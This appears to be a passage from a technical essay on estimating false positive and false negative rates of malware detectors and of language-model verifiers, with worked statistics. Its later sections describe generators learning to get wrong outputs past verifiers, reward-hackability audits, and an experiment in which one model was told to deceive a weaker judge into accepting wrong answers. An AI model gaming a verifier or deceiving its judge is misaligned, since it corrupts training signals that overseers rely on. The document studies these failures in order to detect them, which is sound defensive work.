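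Retraining had a smaller effect in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The original detector, trained on 100,000 files, caught about 90% of malware and blocked about 1% of good files. The researchers then added 1,543 altered ransomware files to its training data. The attacker's success rate on ransomware that the detector had initially caught fell from 12% to 8%. The test used at most 200 files, so the difference is about eight files and could be chance. The attacker was also weak, since random changes had succeeded on 9% of files before the retraining. The researchers didn't retrain the attacker against the new detector, and they don't report how many good files the new detector blocked.

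They also found two problems with the labels. When they ran ten of the altered files from another part of the experiment, only eight worked properly, so some of the "missed malware" may no longer have worked as malware. The software that altered the files also left recognisable traces. A detector that learned to flag those traces would appear hardened in tests with the same software, and it might block good programs that contain the same traces.

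Retraining a malware detector on more altered files doesn't always make it harder to attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports that retraining on a modest number of these files helped some detectors. With more of them, the share of altered malware those detectors missed rose again, to as much as 79%.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) found a similar limit for malicious software packages, which attackers upload to public code libraries. Adding 20% of the altered packages to the training data made the detector much more robust, but adding all of them reduced its performance. Each detector's threshold was set to block 1% of good packages, so the hardened detector couldn't have gained its robustness by blocking more of them. At that threshold, the best original detector caught 95.27% of unaltered malicious packages, and hardening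 did not lower its performance.

### Attack success and missed malware

Many papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of initially detected malware that gets through after alteration. This rate leaves out malware that the detector misses without any alteration. Suppose detector A catches 90% of unaltered malware and an attacker gets 20% of that past it. Detector A then misses 10% + 18% = 28% of all malware. If detector B catches only 50% and the attacker gets 5% of that past it, the attack success rate is much lower, but it misses 52.5% of all malware.

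*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) sets every detector to block the same share of harmless files, then attacks only malware that all the detectors catch. It reports detection of unaltered malware separately. The comparison is fair, but it covers only the most confidently detected malware, so its attack success rate can't be taken as the rate for malware in general.

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, can also mislead. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) measures accuracy, precision and recall on an ordinary test set and on one that adds altered copies of the malware but no extra good files. Suppose the ordinary set contains 1,000 good files and 1,000 malicious ones, and a detector blocks 10 of the good files and 900 of the malicious ones. Its precision is 98.9%. If the researchers add 1,000 altered copies and the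 detector catches 600 of them, precision rises to 99.3%, even though the detector now misses 25% of the malware instead of 10% and still blocks the same 10 good files. Readers can calculate both error rates from precision and recall if they also know how many files of each kind the test contained.

### When malware is rare

When almost all files are good, a detector that blocks even a small share of them can block more good files than malicious ones. The original detector in the ransomware experiment caught about 90% of malware and blocked about 1% of good files. At exactly those rates, a detector scanning a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, would catch 900 malicious files and block 9,990 good ones. The error rates are the same in every row below, but the other measures depend on how common malware is.

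| Share of files that are malware | Share of blocked files that are good | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.94 | 94.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.90 | 98.1% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 0.15 | 99.0% |

In the last row, a detector that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a hardened detector is usable. At the upper limit of 2.7%, the detector that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened would block about 27,000 of every million good files.

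Suppose hardening a malware detector lowered the share of malware it missed from 10% to 5% but raised the share of good files it blocked from 1% to 1.5%. In a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, the detector would catch 50 more malicious files and block 4,995 more good ones. A test of hardening has to be precise enough to detect small changes in the share of good files blocked, particularly since hardening usually adds only altered malware to the training data.

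The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that checks a very accurate generator. Even if the verifier has a low false negative rate, nearly all the outputs it rejects could be correct.

### Tests ordered in time

A test can overstate a detector's performance if the training data includes items from the same period as the test data or later. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that this fault and an unrealistic share of malware commonly inflate published results for Android malware detectors, whose F1 scores reach 0.99. They built a framework that prevents both faults and used it to evaluate three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

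An invented example shows how much a detector's miss rate can rise over time. Suppose a detector misses 1% of malware from families in its training data and 40% from new families. If a random split puts examples of most families in both training and test data, only 5% of the test malware may come from new families. The detector would then miss about 3% of the test malware. A year later, half of all malware might come from new families, and the same detector would miss 20.5%.

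Retrained detectors still need tests that keep the data in chronological order. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the work, found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even when developers retrain them. Labels also arrive late in practice. In one test that Cormack describes, the filters received the correct labels after a delay of typically 500 to 1,000 messages, and nearly all did worse than with immediate labels.

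Attackers' tools also change. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. The share of spam missed rose by 18 percentage points if every test message was spam, or by 36 points if half were legitimate and the filter's accuracy on those stayed the same.

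*More Is Never Less* (2026) separates the effects of an attack from those of time. The researchers retrained malware detectors every month and tested them over 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, under three conditions. The first had no attacker. In the second, an attacker altered the malware each month, but the altered files never entered the training data. In the third, the altered files replaced the originals in the retraining data, so the attack could also affect what the detector learned. The researchers caution that some detectors caught only a handful of malicious files in a month, which made the attack success rate unstable. With five detected files, one more success changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

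A developer could test a verifier in adversarial self-play the same way, using outputs from a later generator than any that contributed to its training data.

### Errors outside the training attack

Hardening a filter against one attacker can make it worse against others, including those who don't try to evade it. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues adapted to disguise A is an extreme case. The ordinary filter had caught 387 undisguised spam messages, all of which the spammer could disguise. The adapted filter was built on the assumption that the spammer always does so, so it gives the undisguised versions zero probability of being spam. By the researchers' formula, if the spammer stopped using the disguise, the filter would accept all 387 and miss at least 80% of the spam, compared with 19.3% in the published test. The same assumption explains why it blocked no good messages, since those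 that resembled undisguised spam now got through.

Newer detectors learn from original and altered malware together, which should prevent such a complete failure, but their performance on unaltered files can still fall. *REPLICANT* (2026) hardened malware detectors against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and found that this lowered their F1 scores in the first month of testing. As malware changed over the following months, most of the hardened detectors held up slightly better than the originals. The F1 scores don't show which of the two error rates changed.

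Hardening can also help against unfamiliar attackers. The detectors in *REPLICANT* resisted both the attack used in training and one they had not met. The researchers attribute this to the variety of altered files that their attacker produced while it was still learning. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Bauer and colleagues (2023) reduced one attack's success rate from 90% to 5% in the best case, and found that training with some types of attack increased robustness to others. Because this happened only for some types, a low success rate for the attack used in training can't replace a test with a different attack.

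## Estimating the error rates before the verifier is used

A developer can estimate both error rates of a finished verifier from a few hundred trusted labels. The labelled outputs must come from the generator that the verifier will judge, and they must include outputs that the verifier rejected. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the verifier's weights, prompt and threshold. The threshold should come from other labelled data, because one chosen for making few errors on a set of labels will usually make more errors elsewhere.
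2. Sample outputs from the generator on problems that neither model trained on, with the same settings as in use.
3. Run the verifier on all of them and count the acceptances.
4. Draw one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones, and get a trusted label for each. Experts who label the outputs should not see the verdicts.
5. Scale each sample up to the size of the group it came from, then calculate the rates.

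Sampling is useful when each label takes an expert's time. If every problem has a known answer that a program can check reliably, the developer can label all the outputs instead.

### A worked example

Suppose the generator writes 10,000 outputs and the verifier accepts 2,700. Experts label 200 accepted outputs and find 60 wrong. They also label 200 rejected outputs and find 6 right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
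|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,700 | 7,300 | 10,000 |
| Labelled right | 140 | 6 | 146 |
| Labelled wrong | 60 | 194 | 254 |
| Estimated right | 1,890 | 219 | 2,109 |
| Estimated wrong | 810 | 7,081 | 7,891 |

Each labelled acceptance stands for 13.5 outputs and each labelled rejection for 36.5. The FPR is 810/7,891 and the FNR is 219/2,109, so both come to about 0.10. The generator's accuracy is about 0.21.

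Without the scaling, the FPR would be 60/254, or 0.24, and the FNR would be 6/146, or 0.04. Both are badly wrong, because acceptances make up half of the labelled outputs but only 27% of all outputs.

If the experts had labelled only accepted outputs, the developer would know the precision, 0.70, but neither error rate. The FPR is a share of all wrong outputs and the FNR is a share of all right ones, and both totals include rejected outputs. If every rejected output were wrong, the FPR would be 0.10 and the FNR 0. If half of them were right, the FPR would be 0.18 and the FNR 0.66.

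### How uncertain the estimates are

Six right outputs among 200 rejections is a small count, and another sample could easily have contained three or ten. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives the range of underlying shares compatible with the count. For 6 out of 200, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. If the true share were 1.1%, six or more right outputs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 6.4%, six or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

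Scaled up to 7,300 rejections, that is between 81 and 469 right outputs. With the other figures held fixed, the FNR could be anywhere from 81/1,971 (about 0.04) to 469/2,359 (about 0.20). The FPR is known more precisely. The interval for 60 out of 200 is about 24% to 37%, which puts the FPR between about 0.08 and 0.12.

Further labels would improve the FNR estimate most if they went to rejected outputs. If experts labelled 600 rejected outputs and found 18 right, the estimate would stay at 0.10, but the range would narrow to about 0.06 to 0.15. A second expert should also check the few rejected outputs labelled as right. If the experts mistakenly labelled an extra 1% of the rejected sample as right, the estimated FNR would rise from 0.10 to 0.13.

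These intervals assume that the labelled outputs are independent. Sixteen solutions to one problem often contain the same mistake, so they carry less information than solutions to sixteen different problems. A developer can label one output per problem or use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the result varies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses a bootstrap that resamples whole units of the test's design, such as questions that two generators both answered. This bootstrap also accounts for the uncertainty in both labelled samples at once, whereas the ranges above vary one count at a time.

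### When the count is zero

A verifier that accepts none of the wrong outputs in a test may still have an FPR above zero. With an FPR of p, the chance of no false positives in n independent wrong outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is close to 3/n for large n (the rule of three). No false positives in 300 wrong outputs therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% requires no false positives in about 3,000. A single false positive in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

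The 300 must be a random sample of all the generator's wrong outputs, because a sample taken only from those the verifier rejected would contain no false positives by definition. Finding 300 wrong outputs can take a lot of labelling. If the generator is right 99% of the time, experts would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs.

Sampling by verdict can take less labelling. Suppose all 200 labelled acceptances in the worked example had been right. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, or about 40 of the 2,700. With about 7,081 wrong outputs among the rejections, the FPR would be at most about 0.6%, a tighter bound than 300 randomly chosen wrong outputs would give.

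Either bound applies only to the generator as it was during the test. An error that affects one wrong output in a thousand fits within a 1% bound, but further training could make it common, so a developer also has to search for rare errors.

### The false positive rate a user needs

Users mostly care about precision, and the resampling formula given earlier shows how it depends on the generator's accuracy and the two error rates. Solving that formula for the FPR gives

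FPR = TPR × accuracy / (1 − accuracy) × (1 − precision) / precision

The table shows the highest FPR that achieves each precision when the TPR is 0.95.

| Accuracy of the generator | Precision 0.90 | Precision 0.95 | Precision 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.0024 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.0096 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.038 |

An FPR of 0.10 is therefore low enough for 95% precision if the generator is right 80% of the time, but far too high if it is right 20% of the time. To support 99% precision in the top row, a test would need no false positives among about 1,250 wrong outputs.

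A developer can often lower the FPR by raising the threshold, but this usually lowers the TPR too. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user who draws outputs until the verifier accepts one needs 1/(acceptance rate) draws on average. With an accuracy of 0.20, a precision of 99% and a TPR of 0.95, that is about 5 draws. If the stricter threshold cut the TPR to 0.50, the user would need about 10 draws, and the FPR would have to fall further, to 0.0013, to keep precision at 99%.

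The calculation should use the generator's accuracy on the problems that users will bring, because precision falls on harder ones.

### The 38 percent figure

Reports of verifier errors often give a percentage without making clear what it is a percentage of. One example is the claim that rule-based checkers have a false negative rate of 38%, which comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times. A rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two language models re-examined these rejected answers, and both judged about 87,000 of them, or 38%, to be right.

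The 87,000 right answers that the checker rejected make up 38.5% of all the answers it rejected. The false negative rate would be 87,000 divided by the number of right answers, including those the checker accepted. The abstract describes the figure as a share of the model's responses, which is different from both. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* correctly describes it in the text as a share of the responses flagged as incorrect, but one of its diagrams presents it as a false negative rate.

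For a rough estimate of the FNR, suppose there were a million answers, all in the required format, and every accepted one was right. The checker would have accepted 774,000 right answers and rejected 87,000, for an FNR of about 0.10. The true figure would be higher if many answers were in the wrong format or if the checker accepted some wrong ones. In the worked example, the FNR is instead higher than the share of rejected outputs that are right (0.10 compared with 3%).

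The 38.5% may also be too low. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 answers that both models had called right and found one mistake, so few of those are likely to be wrong. But they describe no such check of the other 139,000 answers, some of which may have been right even though the models didn't both say so.

Percentages in Gupta and Joshi's survey appear to have the same problem. Its error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500 equal the error counts in an appendix by Cai and colleagues divided by all 500 outputs. The rule-based checker had 52 false negatives (10.4%), and the language-model verifier had 81 false negatives (16.2%) and 168 false positives (33.6%). The 168 false positives were wrong outputs, so at most 332 outputs were right, and the language-model verifier's FNR was at least 81/332, or 24%. The 81 false negatives were right outputs, so at most 419 were wrong, and its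 FPR was at least 168/419, or 40%. If both verifiers judged the same outputs, the rule-based checker's FNR was at least 52/332, or 16%.

This kind of error can carry over into training. If a developer entered an FNR of 0.38 in Cai and colleagues' backward correction when the true FNR was 0.10 and the FPR was zero, correct outputs would earn an average reward of 1.45 instead of 1. Publishing the four counts and the number of outputs in each group prevents the confusion by letting readers calculate whichever rate they need.

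### Appealing a sample of rejections

Cai and colleagues did not use the 38% figure in their own training. They estimated the FNR during training by having the small verifier TinyV re-examine some of the rule-based checker's rejections. At each step, every rejected output has a 10% chance of such an appeal. If TinyV overturns 22 rejections, dividing by 0.10 gives an estimate of 220 false negatives among all the rejections. The researchers then assume that every accepted output is right, which makes the FNR

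estimated false negatives / (estimated false negatives + accepted outputs)

They smooth the estimate by giving the previous value a weight of 0.9 and the new one a weight of 0.1, so that it follows changes in the generator without jumping at every step.

The formula in the paper's main text is wrong. It divides the estimated number of false negatives by the unscaled number of overturned rejections and leaves out the accepted outputs. Apart from some tiny constants, the result always equals 1 divided by the chance of an appeal. With 22 overturned rejections, the formula gives 220/22 = 10, but a rate can't exceed 1. The appendices give the correct version.

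In the worked example, the correct formula gives 220/(220 + 2,700), or 0.075, although the FNR is about 0.10. The estimate is too low because the formula counts all 2,700 accepted outputs as right, when 810 of them are wrong. This error is small for a rule-based checker with almost no false positives. For a language-model judge, the developer has to multiply the number of accepted outputs by the precision, and estimating the precision again requires labels from the accepted group.

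The estimate also depends on the second verifier's accuracy. If TinyV granted every correct appeal but also accepted 2% of the wrong outputs it re-examined, the estimated number of false negatives would rise from about 219 to 361. The estimated FNR would then be 0.16, even if the number of correct outputs accepted by the first verifier were known exactly. Appeals to a human expert or a formal proof checker would avoid this error, and might be affordable if there were only a few per step.

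In one of Cai and colleagues' runs, TinyV overturned 27% of the appeals, which is again a share of rejections. Appeals made up 9.3% of all outputs. If each rejection had a 10% chance of an appeal, the checker rejected about 93% of outputs, and the formula gives an FNR of about 0.78. A rate this high casts doubt on TinyV's verdicts or the reported shares, but the paper does not include the counts needed to resolve this.

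### Estimating error rates from agreement

Statisticians have also developed methods that need no trusted labels. These methods compare the verdicts of several verifiers on the same outputs to infer how often each one errs.

Hui and Walter's method, published in 1980 for medical tests, uses two verifiers and two sets of outputs with different accuracies. It has six unknowns: a TPR and an FPR for each verifier, and an accuracy for each set. On each set, the verifiers can both accept, both reject, or disagree in either direction. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 1, so each set gives three independent equations. The resulting six equations are enough to find the six unknowns, except that a second solution, with correct and incorrect outputs swapped, fits equally well. Assuming that J is positive rules out this second solution.

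Dawid and Skene's 1979 method handles any number of judges. It first treats the majority verdict as the truth and calculates each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each output is right, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable. It repeats the two calculations until the estimates stop changing. With three judges and one set of outputs, there are seven unknowns and seven independent figures.

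Both methods need the verifiers' errors to be independent once it is known whether an output is right. Suppose that of 1,000 outputs, 200 are right, 400 are wrong but plausible, and 400 are obviously wrong. Three judges each accept right and plausible outputs with probability 0.9 and obviously wrong ones with probability 0.1. Their verdicts look exactly like those of independent judges on 600 right outputs and 400 wrong ones, and the method reports the following:

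| | Estimated from agreement | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the generator | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Precision of one judge | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The method has divided the outputs into plausible and implausible ones rather than correct and incorrect ones. Its estimates still fit every pattern of agreement perfectly, so neither more outputs nor a test of fit would reveal the error.

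Training against a verifier tends to produce this situation, because it rewards the generator for wrong outputs that look right. Verifiers trained on the same generator's outputs are also likely to share blind spots, and measured correlations between judges are high even without such training. Hui and Walter's method also requires each verifier's error rates to be the same on both sets of outputs. If the sets come from two generators, or from before and after training, this requirement isn't met whenever the FPR depends on the generator.

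Agreement between verifiers is more informative when they use different evidence, as when a judge reads a program and a test runs it. Even then, a developer needs some trusted labels to check that their errors are independent. The developer can use disagreements to choose which outputs to label, but the sample must also include outputs that all the verifiers accept, because disagreements don't reveal the errors they share.

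### Correcting an acceptance rate with known error rates

Statisticians call the earlier formula, accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR)/J, the Rogan-Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for results based on a judge's verdicts, because the uncorrected rate can be wrong in either direction. The uncorrected rate is too high when accuracy is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when accuracy is above it. For a judge with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1, the two errors cancel only at an accuracy of 0.75. With this judge, a generator whose accuracy improves from 0.60 to 0.90 would appear to improve from 0.66 to 0.84.

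Lee and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. If n is the number of outputs judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs with trusted labels, the variance is approximately

[acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)/n + (1 − accuracy)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/m₀ + accuracy² × TPR × (1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, and accepts 27% of 10,000 outputs. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs labelled, the estimated accuracy is 0.20 ± 0.06. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, because most outputs are wrong. Using the same 200 labels on about 170 wrong outputs and 30 right ones would reduce the uncertainty to ± 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

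Dividing by J² makes the correction useless for a poor verifier. With a TPR of 0.60, an FPR of 0.40 and 100 labels of each kind, the margin around the same accuracy would be about 0.40.

The correction also assumes that the error rates still hold for the outputs being judged. If they don't, the corrected accuracy can be far off. For Zhou's self-judging model, combining the acceptance rate after training with the error rates from before training gives an estimated accuracy of (0.938 − 0.651)/0.313, or about 0.92, when the real accuracy was 0.20.

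Error rates can differ between generators even when neither has trained against the judge. Fiedler measured J for two judges on two generators' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
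| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

For biology, using the same error rates for both generators could produce a confident estimate that the better generator was the worse one. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one generator and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts.

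Lee and colleagues argue that the correction remains valid when the test outputs differ from the labelled ones. This requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether an output is right, so that the error rates stay the same even if the share of right outputs changes. Fiedler's figures are good evidence that real judges can violate this condition, and training against the judge rewards the generator for violating it. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each generator and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Using the same rates across generators requires an interval that includes zero, but such an interval does not prove that the rates are equal, since a small set of labels gives a wide interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses part of the problem by including the judge's TPR and FPR in the estimation and allowing them to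 vary between groups of outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. The developer labels a random sample of the generator's outputs, calculates the verifier's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy on that sample, and subtracts this difference from the acceptance rate on all outputs. Suppose the verifier accepts 27% of a large set. In a labelled sample of 400 outputs, it accepts 112 (28%), but only 84 of the 400 (21%) are correct. The acceptance rate is therefore 7 points too high on the sample, and the estimated accuracy on the large set is 27% − 7% = 20%.

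A common refinement, PPI++, starts from the 21% in the labelled sample and adds only a fraction of the difference between the two acceptance rates (27% − 28%). The fraction is small when the verdicts predict correctness poorly. With the best fraction, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable at low values of J where the Rogan-Gladen correction did not, partly because each generator had its own labels.

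Old labels are a problem for this method too. Before training, the acceptance rate of Zhou's judge was 0.507 above the true accuracy. Subtracting that from the later acceptance rate of 0.938 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.43. This is closer to the true 0.20 than the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 0.92, but still more than twice the true value. Both methods need new labels for the trained generator's outputs.

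### How many labels the verdicts can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much a judge's verdicts can help in estimating a generator's accuracy. They assume that the developer labels a random sample of outputs and has as many verdicts on unlabelled outputs as needed. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, no unbiased method can use the verdicts to reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

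In their main result, Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time but no more often than the generator is right. Such a judge agrees with the labels no more often than one that accepts everything, and its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the savings exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

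With the earlier verifier, which has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, the value of each label depends on the generator's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.20, each label combined with the verdicts is worth about 2.4 labels alone, and the factor-two limit doesn't apply because the verifier agrees with the labels 91% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.95, agreement is slightly below accuracy and each label is worth about 1.7. For Zhou's trained generator and judge, each label is worth about 1.01, so the verdicts add almost nothing to the labels.

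The limit doesn't apply when the developer uses the verifier's verdicts to choose which outputs to label, as in the procedure at the start. With the 95% accurate generator, the verifier rejects only 9% of outputs, but about half of those are right, so they account for much of the uncertainty. The margin of error is smallest when about 41% of the labels go to rejected outputs. Each label is then worth about 3.7 random labels used alone. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for prediction-powered inference and 1.4 for random labels alone. The developer needs a small pilot sample to find a good split between accepted and rejected outputs, but even a rough split helps.

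These savings apply to estimates of the generator's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not cover the FPR or FNR, and a developer can't tell from a verifier's own verdicts which of its acceptances are wrong. A developer who wants a tight bound on the FPR still needs enough trusted labels on accepted outputs.

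## Searching for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts

A random sample can miss a rare systematic error, as in the earlier example of a phrase that appeared in only one wrong output in a thousand. The generator is more likely to find the error during training, because it produces new outputs at every step and learns to repeat those that pass. A deliberate search can expose the error before the generator finds it.

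A search provides examples of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts and a measure of how hard they are to find, such as the number of outputs the attacker had to try. It doesn't provide an error rate for ordinary use, because the attacker chooses what to test and keeps what works. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated altered outputs for three kinds of task. At first, between 51% and 89% of the test cases passed a faulty verifier and failed a stricter one. After the program kept the successful cases and altered them further for one round, the share was 100% for all three kinds of task, although the verifiers hadn't changed.

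### A sequence of tests

The tests below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. In each test, the developer freezes the verifier and checks the outputs it accepts against trusted labels. The blocking rules are proposals, and the developer should set the limits before seeing any results.

| Test | What goes in | What the developer records | Result that should block use |
|---|---|---|---|
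| Planted errors | Right outputs, each with one known error added | The verdicts before and after the change, by kind of error | The verifier accepts an error that the developer requires it to catch |
| Automatic mutation | Many program-generated variants, some wrong and some right but in another form | FPR and FNR for each kind of change, and the share of variants the verifier could read | One kind of wrong variant passes repeatedly, or a common right form fails |
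| Best-of-N selection | N ordinary outputs per problem, with N rising from 1 | The verifier's score and the true accuracy of the chosen outputs at each N | Accuracy falls or stalls while the score rises, although right outputs are available |
| Fresh attacker | Outputs from a new generator trained to get wrong outputs accepted | FPR after each amount of training | FPR exceeds the limit within the amount of training the real generator will receive |
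| Other generators | Outputs from earlier rounds and from models outside the loop | FPR and FNR for each generator | FPR exceeds the limit for any generator that the verifier may have to judge |

### Planted errors and automatic mutation

Developers can plant errors to test whether a verifier enforces requirements that they can state in advance. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) does this for the verifiers of two benchmarks for software agents. The researchers carried out extra actions, such as repeating a change that the agent should make only once, and checked whether the verifier still passed the task. If a task template's checks don't cover a side effect, the verifier misses it in every run of that template, so the error is systematic. The study identifies such templates but doesn't measure their effect on training.

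Mutation automates the search for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. In Ray's study, a program altered tool calls (structured requests to run another program, written in the JSON format), short Python functions and answers to arithmetic problems. Ray compared a loose verifier with deliberate bugs to a strict one on the same cases. The rates are averages over ten runs.

| Task family | Wrong outputs per run | Right outputs per run | FPR, loose verifier | FPR, strict verifier |
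|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 120 | 80 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 0.557 | 0 |

The high rates show that the search can detect these faults, but they don't estimate how often verifiers in use fail, because Ray planted the bugs, kept the tasks small and chose mutations that targeted those bugs. The tool-call and code tests contained no correct outputs, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero. In a separate test of 20 programs, the strict code verifier accepted all 4 correct ones and rejected all 16 wrong ones, while the loose verifier accepted all 20.

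A copy of the verifier with one check removed is also useful in a real audit. If a search finds no wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, the verifier may be sound or the search may be weak. The developer can run the same search on the loosened copy. If it finds nothing there either, the empty result on the original verifier isn't evidence of safety.

For maths, restoring the requirement for a marked final answer cut the number of accepted wrong outputs from 100 to 28 out of 120. Restoring the check for contradictory answers removed none of the 28, and then restoring a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all.

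Ray also replayed some of the cases on existing open-source validators. One of them, math-verify, accepted all 40 right maths responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In those 10, the correct number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with the study's stricter rule about what counts as an answer. A stricter checker based on the SymPy algebra library accepted all 40 right responses and no wrong ones, but it could read 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

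Ray warns that a verifier can lower its FPR by accepting fewer forms of answer, and recommends reporting acceptance and coverage alongside FPR. In the replay, the stricter checker lost no right answers, and acceptance fell from 50 responses to 40 only because it rejected false positives. It could lose some right answers in a test where they were more varied. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

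The third validator, jsonschema, checks the structure of JSON data. It rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them. Its false positive rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether it would catch a readable call with the wrong contents.

Mutation can also expose faults that an intelligent attacker overlooks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) altered the reference outputs of 40 scientific computing tasks by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows and making similar changes, then gave the 780 altered outputs to the tasks' verifiers. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that accepted missing values in place of numbers. Language models told to attack the same benchmark had broken none of those five. Rajan explains that attackers look for shortcuts, while mutation finds loose tolerances and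 fields that the verifier never reads.

The share of mutants that pass isn't an ordinary error rate. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of maths verifiers, doesn't estimate the effect on any model's benchmark score, because the variants don't occur equally often in real outputs.

### Best-of-N selection at rising N

Best-of-N selection tests the verifier on mistakes the generator actually makes. The developer samples many outputs per problem, gets a trusted label for each, and calculates the accuracy of the verifier's choice at N = 1, 2, 4 and so on. One large batch of outputs per problem is enough for every N.

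Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, ran this test on programs made of four simple operations. A program's true score was the share of eight test cases it matched. The verifier was a shallow model that scored programs from the operations they contained, without running them. With one program per task, the average true score was 0.079. With 2,048 programs per task, choosing by execution gave 0.831, but the verifier's choices scored only 0.104. The true score of the verifier's choices had peaked near 512 programs per task, while the verifier's own score rose throughout. A test that ended at 512 would have missed the decline.

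The decline didn't recur in a larger set of possible programs. There, a weak verifier's choices levelled off, while a stronger verifier's kept improving up to N = 4,096. The stronger verifier still achieved only 59% of the score that execution did. The developer should therefore compare each choice with the best output available, because accuracy can rise even as the choices fall further short of that output.

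Reddy M and Karmakar made the same comparison for language-model judges on MBPP, using unit tests to measure the true score. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the chosen programs achieved 84% of the best available score at N = 2 and 73% at N = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

Optimisation pressure grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of samples. Drawing 1,024 samples applies about twice as much pressure as drawing 32, but takes 32 times the compute. A verifier that works at N = 32 may therefore still fail during a long training run.

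### Attackers that aim at the verifier

One easy directed attack is to ask a capable model to defend wrong answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) did this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and told it to argue for a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't know about the deception, could challenge the argument for up to 12 rounds before deciding.

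Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In a second condition, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 of 198 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. Under the protocol, four runs with unreadable replies counted as rejections. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rates cover two specified strategies and don't bound how often an attacker free to choose any strategy could succeed.

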